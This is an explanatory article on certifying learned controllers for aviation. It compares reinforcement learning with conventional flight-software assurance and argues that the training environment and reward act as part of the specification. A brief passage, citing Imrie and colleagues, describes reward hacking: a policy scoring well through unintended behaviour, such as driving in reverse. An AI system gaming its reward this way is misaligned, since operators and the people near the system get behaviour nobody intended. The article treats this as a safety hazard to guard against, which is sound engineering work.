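# Environment Definition in the Certification of Learned Control Systems

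## What does it mean to train and to certify a controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next, such as how far to open a throttle or how much insulin to deliver. Engineers have traditionally written the rule for making these decisions themselves. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and the finished rule is called a policy. Before a company may put a controller in an aircraft, an authority has to certify it, which means accepting evidence that the controller meets the safety requirements.

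An environment definition is a document that states what a policy's training environment contained, over what ranges and with what probabilities, and how all this differs from real operation. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), an academic proposal from Delft University of Technology, makes it one of the main elements of a certification scheme. When the paper appeared, no aviation regulator had issued specific guidelines for certifying reinforcement learning.

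### The feedback loop

In cruise control, the usual classroom example, the driver sets a speed and a sensor measures the actual speed. The controller compares the two, and an actuator (the throttle) opens or closes to reduce the difference. Engineers call the controlled system, here the car, the plant. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) contrasts this closed loop with open-loop control, where one makes a plan and executes it. An open-loop cruise control would hold the throttle at the setting that gives the right speed on flat road, so the car would slow down when climbing a hill.

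The hill is a disturbance, an influence on the plant that the controller does not command. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a companion page to a control textbook, models the car with a force balance:

m · dv/dt = F − F_d

Here m is the car's mass, v its speed, F the driving force at the wheels and F_d the disturbance force, which combines gravity on a slope, rolling friction and air drag. The controller takes one more line:

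u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫ e dt

The throttle signal u depends on the current speed error e, the error accumulated so far, and two constants, k_p and k_i, that an engineer chooses. In Caltech's simulation, the car reaches the desired speed in about five seconds even when its mass varies by a factor of three. Ulusoy's *Components of a Feedback Control System* distinguishes disturbances, which affect the car's motion, from sensor noise, which affects only the measurement.

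That second equation fully determines what this controller does. A learned controller sits at the same place in the loop, but nobody writes its equation down beforehand.

### Reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, give the formal version in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Their "agent" is the engineer's controller, their "environment" is the plant, and their "action" is the control signal. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives a state S_t and picks an action A_t. One step later it gets a number, the reward R_{t+1}, and finds itself in a new state S_{t+1}. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a set of states, actions and rewards together with a function for the dynamics:

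p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{S_t = s′, R_t = r | S_{t−1} = s, A_{t−1} = a}

For every state s and action a, the environment's dynamics function gives the probability of each possible next state s′ and reward r, and those probabilities sum to 1. The Markov condition requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a car's engine responds late, for example, the state must include the last few throttle commands as well as the speed.

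One of the chapter's examples is small enough to work by hand. A robot collects empty cans, and its battery is either high or low. On a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. A search leaves the battery low with probability β and brings in r_search cans on average. With probability 1 − β the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. So the expected reward of one search on a low battery is

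β · r_search − 3(1 − β)

Suppose r_search is 2. The search is then worth 1.5 if β is 0.9, but −0.5 if β is 0.5. In the second case, the robot does better to go home and recharge, which is worth 0.

A policy, written π, is the rule that settles such choices in every state. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, define it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

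G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

T is the last step of an episode, which is one self-contained practice run. For tasks that never end, designers usually give later rewards less weight so that the sum stays finite.

The word "environment" can mislead because its scope varies between sources. Sutton and Barto count as environment anything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's own motors and sensors and the calculation of the reward. Ribeiro and colleagues use "agent" for the aircraft or other equipment that carries out the actions, and put its performance limits under a separate heading. Sutton and Barto's wider sense is safer for an environment definition, because a slow actuator affects what the policy learns just as gusty weather does.

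### How the policy learns, and when it stops

van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum, work through an automatic gearbox. The state consists of speed, engine revs and current gear, and the actions are to shift up, shift down or stay. The learner earns a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time it took, and small rewards for speed along the way. It pays a penalty if it is still too slow after 40 seconds, and another for any shift that would break the gearbox. Most of the time it takes the action it currently rates highest. With a small probability ε it takes a random one, in case something better turns up.

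This is training by interaction, in which the learner's own choices determine what data it sees next. The alternative is to train on recorded data, such as logs of human drivers, but then the learner cannot find out what would have happened if the driver had shifted earlier. Ribeiro and colleagues would still require the applicant to prove that such data represent the policy's environment fairly and more or less completely.

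They call training by interaction "online" and training from recorded data "offline". Van Wesel and Goodloe use the same words to distinguish learning after deployment from learning before it. It is clearer to avoid both words and to describe training as using interaction or recorded data, and learning as continuing or frozen after deployment.

A frozen policy stops changing before it is deployed. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that it then gives the same output for the same input, so conventional verification methods apply. (This holds only if the policy picks a single action for each state. If it samples actions from a distribution, freezing it fixes only the probabilities.) A policy that keeps learning in service is much harder to verify, since every update can invalidate earlier verification. They conclude that such a policy has to be verified at run time. The case study *Explainable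 Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learns in a simulated airspace and whose policy stays frozen when it receives live traffic data.

### The parts of an environment definition

Imrie and colleagues illustrate their assurance method with a two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid hitting an obstacle. The example includes most of what an environment definition would have to contain.

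| Part | What it fixes | In the delivery vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed variables | What information the policy can act on | 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle |
| Dynamics | How the plant responds to each action | The vehicle model in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulation package |
| Starting states | Which situations come up often in practice and which hardly ever | Random positions for the vehicle and every object |
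| Disturbances | Which outside influences act on the plant, how strongly and how often | None stated |
| Delays and sensor errors | How late and how wrong the readings and commands are | None stated |
| Actuator limits | What the plant can physically do on command | Wheel speeds between −1 and 1 |
| Other agents | Who else acts, and how they react to the plant | None stated |
| Reward | What counts as good or bad, and how much of one offsets the other | Credit for getting closer to the goal; a penalty of 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision |
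| Episode end | When a practice run stops, and so what the policy never experiences | Goal reached, collision, or 500 steps |

The rows marked "none stated" matter little in a demonstration that stays in the simulator, but they would be serious omissions for an aircraft. Training fits a policy to delays and actuator limits even when nobody specifies them, because they affect which actions work. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the policy then depends on the same performance and response times in service, so it works less well on a worn or slower aircraft. Other agents pose a different problem, because many aircraft reacting to one another produce traffic patterns that no single aircraft's behaviour explains. These patterns depend on how many aircraft there are and what each can do.

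The reward row needs as much care as the physics. Imrie and colleagues warn of reward hacking, where a policy scores well by doing something its designers did not want. The delivery vehicle in their example might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

The training environment sometimes differs from the operating environment on purpose. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step, so a real mission lasts at most 250 steps. Training episodes ran for up to 500 steps so the learner could explore more. This is reasonable, but an environment definition has to record the difference.

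### Certification and its vocabulary

The applicant is the organisation that wants approval, and the authority is the body that grants it. In European aviation, this is often the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The authority sets requirements, which are statements that must hold for the product. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that a requirement holds, such as a specified test or adherence to a recognised standard. Aviation's software standards provide much of the means of compliance for conventional code. Ribeiro and colleagues say the existing framework provides no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning. An applicant could therefore have a safe policy but no accepted way to show that it is safe.

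How much evidence the authority wants depends on the assurance level, a grade that follows from how bad a failure could be. Ribeiro and colleagues build theirs on the severity categories of the International Civil Aviation Organization:

- Level A, catastrophic: loss of safe operation or control, with possibly many deaths.
- Level B, hazardous: the same loss, with potentially fatal injuries.
- Level C, major: less efficient operation, discomfort, or injuries to a few people.
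- Level D, minor: thinner safety margins, which a human operator can make up for.

They also consider how much authority the policy has compared with the human user. The levels are cumulative, so an applicant at Level C must also meet the Level D requirements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, states the same principle more generally, saying that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

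A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result or an analysis. Imrie and colleagues' method builds the part of the safety case that concerns the learned component. It has six stages, from scoping to deployment, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

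The "stated conditions" make up the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions within which a system is designed to work. EASA wants evidence that an AI-based system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain's boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for. Two of the stated assumptions for the NASA gearbox, no slopes steeper than 20% and forward motion only, amount to a small ODD.

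An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which a controller may be used, and a list of ranges may be enough for that. An environment definition describes the conditions the controller trains in, so it also needs their frequencies. Suppose a gearbox policy meets a 20% slope, the steepest in its ODD, only once in ten thousand episodes. Its training covers the full range of slopes, but the policy gets almost no practice on the steepest.

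### Verification and validation

Verifying a controller means checking that it meets its requirements, while validating it means checking that those requirements, and the models used to check them, were the right ones.

Some requirements are easy to verify. For example, the gearbox must never shift down from first gear, and with a frozen policy an engineer can check the chosen action in each state where the car is in first gear. Verifying that no shift pushes the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute also requires a model of how the engine responds. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest verifying a probabilistic version, for example that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 10⁻⁵. They add that a model learned during training is useful for this only if the training environment represents the real one.

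The delivery vehicle had to arrive with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. A separate team, whose plan the developers could not see, ran 500 trials with random positions. The vehicle arrived in 60.8% of them, averaged 15.51 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4%. The team then ran 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Arrivals fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues count this as failing the first two requirements and send the design back for another round.

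With 500 trials, the sampling error on the arrival rate is about two percentage points, so a measured rate of 60.8% is weak evidence that the true rate is above 60%. Likewise, 57.6% of 250 trials does not establish that the true rate is below 60%. An average of 23.48 steps means that some missions took more than 20, but some may also have done so when the average was 15.51.

More trials would measure the arrival rate more precisely, but they would not show whether 60% is good enough for a delivery vehicle, which is a question of validation. The 20-step limit also needs validation. It came from a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of how a design could go wrong. The method treats such system-level requirements as correct and leaves their justification to the overall safety case. The simulator needs validation too. Training and verification both took place in simulation, so the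 trials provide no evidence about a physical vehicle. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a real robot.

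## How is conventional control software certified?

Engineers who design a flight control law by hand also work from a model of the aircraft, so much of their evidence comes from simulation too. A simple example is a law that holds the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon:

δ = k_θ · (θ_sel − θ) − k_q · q

Here δ is the command to the elevator, the movable surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The pilot selects the angle θ_sel, and sensors measure the actual angle θ and the rate q at which it is changing. The second term damps the motion. Engineers choose the constants k_θ and k_q, and certification requires showing that their choice is safe on the real aircraft. The law is an illustration, but it would go through the steps below on a large passenger aircraft in the United States.

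### From hazard to assurance level

The binding rule is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule. It is not law, and an applicant may propose another method. The circular recognises several industry guidelines, including ARP4754 (currently ARP4754B) for developing aircraft and their systems and DO-178 (currently DO-178C) for software.

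Certification starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers determine what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or behaved incorrectly. If pitch hold switches off, the effect is minor because the pilot can fly by hand, but if it commands full nose-down close to the ground, everyone on board may die. The more severe failure condition determines how much assurance the function needs.

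| Worst failure condition | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | No limit | E |
| Minor | About 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D |
| Major | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities come from the FAA circular, and the levels come from DO-178C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) lists the levels in the same order of severity. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26.

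The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident statistics. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s, and people in the industry attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That is four system-related accidents per ten million hours, and the objective became less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

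A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. If a particular catastrophic condition occurs at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of seeing it in that time is about 9%. A hundred conditions at that limit would cause about nine accidents.

A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. So the designers of the pitch hold might use two computers and let the elevator move only when both agree. If each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of issuing a false command during a one-hour flight, and the two fail independently, the chance that both do so is at most 10⁻¹⁰. ARP4754 also allows lower assurance levels for parts that can cause a catastrophe only by failing together, if the applicant shows that they are independent.

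Some numbers in such a calculation describe the environment. A system that protects the aircraft from gusts matters only in a gust, so the analysis combines the probability that the system has failed with the probability of a gust. An appendix to the circular lists accepted probabilities for environmental factors and flight conditions, and the FAA sponsored studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to support them. Other parts of the environment, such as crew and maintenance errors, are not assigned a probability because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate one.

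### Why software has a level but no failure probability

Software does not wear out like a hydraulic pump, whose failure rate can be roughly estimated from records of other pumps. An error in a program is present from the first flight, and the same inputs in the same internal state trigger it every time. How often it causes trouble depends on how often those inputs occur. A program's failure rate therefore depends partly on its environment and can be very different on another aircraft.

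Testing cannot supply the number either. If a program runs for n hours in representative conditions without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. Running the same program on two computers does not help, because an error in the program affects both.

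Under the FAA circular's definitions, an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or in the code, may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. Where that is impossible or impractical, the circular allows development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

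The 10⁻⁹ calculation for the pitch hold therefore covers sensors, computers and actuators, and assumes that Level A software is good enough. There is no accepted way to convert Level A into a failure rate. The applicant has followed the most demanding process available, but this is weaker evidence of safety than measuring the risk. The FAA treats even the calculated figure as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting it is not always enough for approval.

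### Designing the law on a model of the aircraft

To choose k_θ and k_q, engineers need equations for how the aircraft responds. The full equations are nonlinear, so for each flight condition (a combination of speed, altitude, weight and balance) they use a linear approximation that is accurate for small movements:

dx/dt = A·x + B·δ + E·w

The vector x holds the departures from steady flight, such as a small change in pitch angle or airspeed, and w is the wind disturbance. The matrices A, B and E describe this aircraft in this flight condition. Their entries include the stability and control derivatives, such as how strongly one degree of elevator accelerates the nose upwards. Engineers estimate these derivatives from wind tunnel tests and computation before the aircraft flies.

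The conditions to cover come from the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which the aircraft may fly. The circular requires the applicant to consider the full normal envelope in the flight manual, any changes to it in emergency procedures, and outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. Certification standards and precedent limit how severe those outside conditions need to be, so the applicant does not have to define the worst case.

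The gust rule for large aircraft shows how exact such a definition can be. It prescribes a single gust whose speed U rises and falls smoothly with the distance s that the aircraft has flown into it:

U = (U_ds / 2) · [1 − cos(π·s / H)]

H is the distance over which the gust builds to its peak, and the applicant has to try enough values between 30 and 350 feet to find the worst. The rule also sets the peak speed U_ds according to altitude, flight speed and H. This gust is mainly for checking the structure's strength, but the analysis has to include the control system where it significantly affects the loads.

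Designers model continuous turbulence as random gusts of a stated intensity. *MIL-DTL-9490E*, a US military specification, sets pitch-hold requirements for both smooth air and turbulence. In smooth air, the aircraft must stay within half a degree of the selected pitch angle, and after a five-degree disturbance it must return to that accuracy within five seconds (three for fighters). In turbulence of the specified intensity, the root-mean-square deviation may reach five degrees, a limit that would have no definite meaning without the turbulence model.

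### What stability margins protect against

The model will be wrong to some extent, and stability margins are the standard allowance for that. Suppose turbulence rocks the nose up and down at a steady frequency. The controller pushes against the motion, but its correction arrives late because the sensors, computer, elevator and aircraft all take time to respond. If the correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the nose the way it is already going. If it is also as large as the original motion, the oscillation continues after the turbulence stops.

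The gain margin is how much stronger the loop could become before that happens. The phase margin is how much extra lag it could take at the critical frequency, where the correction is as large as the motion. The customary minimums are 6 decibels and 45 degrees. Six decibels is a factor of two, so the aircraft could respond to the elevator twice as strongly as the model predicts and the loop would still be just short of instability. Forty-five degrees is an eighth of a cycle, which is about 0.26 seconds of unmodeled delay for a loop whose critical frequency is 3 radians per second. The loop may become unstable if both errors occur together, even if each is within its own margin.

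*An Investigation of Rotorcraft Stability-Phase Margin Requirements in Hover*, by Blanken, Lusardi and colleagues, traces these figures to SAE 94900, an industry standard that incorporates the US Department of Defense specification for flight control systems. The standard requires margins of 45 degrees and 6 decibels in the worst flight condition. At least half of each margin must remain when the most important derivatives are off by up to 20%. The US military has asked for larger margins, 60 degrees and 8 decibels, at frequencies where the airframe bends, because models are harder to correct there.

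Blanken and colleagues say that the minimum margins rest largely on historical rules of thumb and are not well supported by published data. They had ten test pilots fly simulated rotorcraft with different margins. For the smallest aircraft, about the size of a Black Hawk helicopter, reducing the phase margin from 55.4 to 23.6 degrees roughly doubled the range of disturbance frequencies that the controller could counteract (from 0.98 to 2.1 radians per second). But with margins of 20 to 23 degrees, the pilots encountered objectionable oscillations, which their own corrections tended to make worse. Some real programmes have accepted phase margins below 45 degrees. The CH-47F helicopter, for example, handled well with a roll margin of about 30 degrees.

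A large margin therefore costs performance in gusts, and 45 degrees is a compromise that has worked. It is still a calculation on a linear model at selected flight conditions. An elevator that reaches its maximum speed, for example, adds lag that the linear model leaves out, so engineers have to check such effects separately. (A learned policy usually has no fixed gains, so these margins do not carry over to it directly.)

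### From requirements to tested code

Suppose the finished design requires that pitch hold be active only if the pilot has switched it on and at least one of two attitude sensors is valid. Under DO-178C, developers refine this requirement into software requirements, then into code. They also establish traceability by recording links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from all the code back to a requirement. The links help them find missing functions, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

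AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), an industry report with FAA and NASA participation, states that current assurance processes require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the source code, and that a trained network lacks such behaviour.

Testers write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

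The rule for pitch hold has three conditions, A and (B or C), where A means "switched on", B "first sensor valid" and C "second sensor valid". There are eight combinations, and four are enough:

| Test | A: switched on | B: first sensor valid | C: second sensor valid | Active? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

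Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. The result also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in B, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in C. Decision coverage alone would need only tests 1 and 2, and a program that ignored the second sensor would pass both. *MC/DC*, a page by the test-tool maker LDRA, gives the minimum as n + 1 tests for n conditions. Testing all combinations takes 2ⁿ, so for ten conditions the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

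MC/DC can still miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". The function is then active whenever the second sensor is valid, even if the pilot has switched it off. All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code as well. A tester who worked from the requirement would probably try "switched off, both sensors valid" and find the error. This is why DO-178C has developers derive tests from requirements and use coverage to find gaps in them.

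*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) is a guide to checking such coverage claims. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) cites an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Models, proofs and tools

Many teams draw control laws as block diagrams, simulate them, and use a code generator to produce the source code instead of writing it by hand. DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, covers this practice. The team must still have requirements separate from the diagram, or it would only be checking the diagram against itself. Simulating the diagram can replace some reviews and tests, but the team must also test the compiled program on the flight computer.

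DO-333 does the same for formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a design or program. A proof might establish that the elevator command stays within its limits for every combination of inputs in a stated range, while tests could only sample that range. But a proof that the aircraft stays stable has to include equations for the aircraft, and it applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that those equations are accurate.

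DO-330 covers the tools. A team must qualify a tool, meaning show that it works as specified, if they use it to automate, shorten or skip a required step and do not check its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into the flight software, such as code generators, and more lenient for tools that could only fail to detect one, such as coverage analysers. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues includes advice on qualifying a coverage analyser.

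On a literal reading, a simulator that trains a policy could count as such a tool, because an error in the simulator can end up in the policy's behaviour, and the policy is part of the airborne software. For a Level A function, the simulator would then need qualification at the strictest level. The applicant could reply that engineers have long chosen gains like k_θ in simulators without qualifying them, because later checks would catch a bad gain. This argument holds for a policy only if the later checks are just as thorough and do not rely on the simulator that trained it.

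No authority seems to have published a ruling on this, but researchers have studied the wider subject. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which proposes a Level C machine learning system, cites a workshop paper on tool qualification in machine learning for aircraft.

Qualifying a simulator would show only that it meets its own requirements. If those requirements contain the wrong gust model, the qualified simulator will still produce the wrong gusts.

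### Rigs and flight test

Before the first flight, engineers connect the real flight computer, and often the real actuators, to a simulated aircraft in a setup called a hardware-in-the-loop rig. *MIL-F-18372(Aer)*, an older US Navy specification, required a working mock-up or simulator of the more complex control systems and a report comparing its results with the analysis. Such tests expose delays and friction that the equations left out. On one B-52 bomber, ground tests of a new autopilot produced a 4.2-hertz oscillation of the control column as soon as it was installed. Engineers eliminated the oscillation by reducing the loop gain near that frequency.

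A rig usually takes its aerodynamics from the same model that the designers used, so it cannot reveal an error in the aerodynamics, but a flight test can. The crew moves the elevator in a planned pattern while instruments record the response. Engineers then adjust the model's derivatives until it reproduces the recording. If the elevator is 30% more powerful than predicted, the loop gain rises by a factor of 1.3, or 2.3 decibels, and a gain margin of 6 decibels shrinks to 3.7. The aircraft is still stable because the margin absorbed the error. The engineers can divide both constants by 1.3 to restore the margin, but they then have to verify the changed software again.

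Test crews start in the middle of the flight envelope and work outwards, comparing each result with the prediction before they go further. They can fly only a limited number of conditions, and they cannot produce the design gust on demand. For the remaining conditions, the applicant relies on the corrected model. The applicant's evidence is much better than before the first flight, because crews have checked the model's predictions against real measurements, but it is weakest where nobody has flown.

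### Ariane 501

The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket did what its designers had specified. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. Both inertial reference systems, which measure position and movement, had failed at almost the same time.

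Their software came from Ariane 4. The function that aligned the unit before launch kept running after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 requirement, although it served no purpose on Ariane 5 by then. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they expected the number to stay well below the limit, as it did on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut itself down, as specified. The backup unit ran the same program and had failed a moment earlier for the same reason. With no valid guidance data, the rocket swung its nozzles to their limits.

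No civil aviation authority had certified this software, and DO-178 did not govern it, but it had passed the programme's own qualification and flown successfully on Ariane 4. Structural coverage would not have exposed the problem. The conversion is a single statement with no conditions, so one test with an Ariane 4 trajectory covers it completely. DO-178C has reviewers look for arithmetic overflow, but they would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to see that it could happen here. According to BTW Media, the inertial system's specification omitted that trajectory, and the closed-loop tests used simulated outputs instead of the real units.

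ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete closed-loop tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as feasible. After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators ran the inertial software in a simulation with the rocket's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

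## Why does the environment matter more when the controller is learned?

After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators could point to one line of code and to the assumption about the rocket's trajectory that the line relied on. A learned policy has no such line, so if it does something dangerous, the cause may lie in many thousands of numbers in a neural network. Nobody chose those numbers individually, but people did choose the environment in which an algorithm found them.

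Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, describe this as a move from deduction to induction. A specification used to concern only the code, and they think it must now cover the data and the learning process too. In reinforcement learning the data come from the environment, and the argument for treating it as a kind of specification goes as follows:

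1. Nobody writes down what the policy should do in each state.
2. The training algorithm works this out from the dynamics and the reward.
3. A change in either can therefore change what the policy does, even if the rest of the software stays the same.
4. The dynamics and the reward thus do part of the work that written requirements do for conventional software.

The second step is a simplification, because the choice of algorithm, the size of the network and the random numbers used in training also affect the result. Two training runs in the same environment can therefore produce different policies. These other factors determine how close training gets to the best policy, which the environment defines.

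### A landing decision

Suppose an aircraft is approaching a runway in gusty weather and the policy has two actions. Continuing the landing earns 1 if it succeeds and costs 20 if a gust causes a hard landing. Going around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away, always earns 0.5. If p is the probability of a hard landing, the expected reward for continuing is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−20) = 1 − 21p

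This equals 0.5 when p is about 0.024. Below that value it is better to continue, and above it, to go around.

In a simulator where p is 0.02, continuing is worth 0.58, so the policy learns to continue. If p is really 0.03, continuing is worth only 0.37 and the policy should go around. The policy will still continue, and about three approaches in every hundred will end in a hard landing.

An error of this size is easy to make. Suppose engineers estimate p from 1,000 recorded approaches and the true value is 0.03. They should expect 30 hard landings, but they have about an 11% chance of seeing 23 or fewer, which would put their estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

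A small change in the reward can have the same effect. With p at 0.02, raising the penalty for a hard landing from 20 to 25 reduces the value of continuing to 0.48, so the policy goes around.

A written rule, such as "go around if the reported gusts exceed 25 knots", stays the same whatever value of p the simulator uses. It may be a bad rule, but a reviewer can read it and ask where the 25 came from.

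Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that the best policy for one set of parameters may be highly sensitive to small changes in them. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example with two nearly identical environments. Always going left is the best policy in the first environment, but in the second it does worse than choosing left or right at random. Going right is close to the best choice in the first and is the best in the second, but training only in the first would not favor it.

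Shao and Gupta (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, identify conditions under which small errors in a model cause only small changes in the best policy and its value. In the landing example, the value of the best action changes smoothly with p, although the action switches abruptly. Near the threshold the two actions are worth almost the same, so choosing the wrong one loses little reward. That choice can still matter a great deal for safety, because at the threshold one in 42 continued approaches ends in a hard landing.

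Engineers can also train for a range of values instead of a single estimate. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describe how to look for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of plausible transition probabilities. If p may lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.03, the worst case for continuing is 0.37, so the robust policy goes around. If p is actually 0.02, this lowers the return by 0.08 per approach. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds a way to break ties. If the range ended exactly at the threshold, both actions would have a worst case of 0.5, and the tie-break would favour continuing because it has a higher return for every smaller p.

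Robust training makes a policy less dependent on a single value of p, but someone still has to choose the range of values. If they choose 0.01 to 0.02, the robust policy continues, which is just as wrong if p is actually 0.03.

### How far the environment is a specification

The reward in the landing example sets a safety requirement that nobody stated, because it makes up to one hard landing in 42 approaches acceptable. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require raising the penalty for a hard landing from 20 to about 500,000.

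Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, do the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. They work out how often a car could crash before a given reward function would rate staying parked as highly as driving. Of the nine published reward functions they could analyse, seven rated a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked. None demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this hardly matters.)

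Researchers have a practical reason for penalizing crashes lightly. A large penalty early in training can produce a car that never moves, because it does not yet drive well enough to justify the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They regard the true reward function as part of the task specification, which should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

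Of the ten papers examined most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, how later rewards are weighted, when an episode ends and how long a time step lasts. Existing standards do not supply these details. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that neither of the road-vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF defines safety in a way that designers can turn into a reward.

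Still, a written specification lists requirements, and a tester can fail a program for violating them. An environment has no such list, and engineers discover what it rewards partly by training a policy in it. Some of what it rewards may be unintended. For example, if every simulated runway is dry, the policy may come to rely on the grip of a dry runway.

A learned controller still has written requirements at the top level. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the delivery vehicle had limits for energy, unsafe zones and collisions before training began. But a learned policy lacks the layer of requirements that conventional software has between such limits and the code. Imrie and colleagues explain that designers usually do not know which action is right in each state, since this is what they want the learner to find out. Designers therefore have to judge whole sequences of behaviour.

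Control engineers have long used optimisation too. A linear-quadratic regulator, for example, gets its gains from the plant's matrices A and B and a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. But the resulting controller is a short formula whose stability margins engineers can calculate. Conventional and learned control therefore differ in degree, and the table describes typical cases.

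| | Conventional control law | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of behaviour | Engineers write the rule and choose or calculate its constants | A training algorithm finds the rule from the dynamics and reward |
| Place of environmental assumptions | Requirements, design models and safety analyses | The same documents, plus the simulator's code and settings and the reward |
| Traceability | From each requirement to code and tests, and back | From each requirement to the environment, reward and tests, but not to individual network weights |
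| Effect of a model error | Usually reduces the margins of a known law, and can make it unstable | Can do the same, and can also change which action the policy prefers |
| Evidence | Reviews, tests with code coverage, stability margins, rig and flight tests | Tests and analysis of the policy together with a plant model, rig and flight tests, and evidence about the training environment |
| Effect of a change | Engineers trace what the change affects and verify those parts again | Retraining can alter behaviour anywhere, so all of it may need verifying again |

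Code coverage is missing from the learned column because it reveals little about a neural network. Most networks execute the same statements for every input, so a single test can cover every statement. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that retraining may redefine the weights that connect inputs to actions, rather than only extend the policy. In safety-critical uses, they would treat the retrained network as a new model that needs its own certification.

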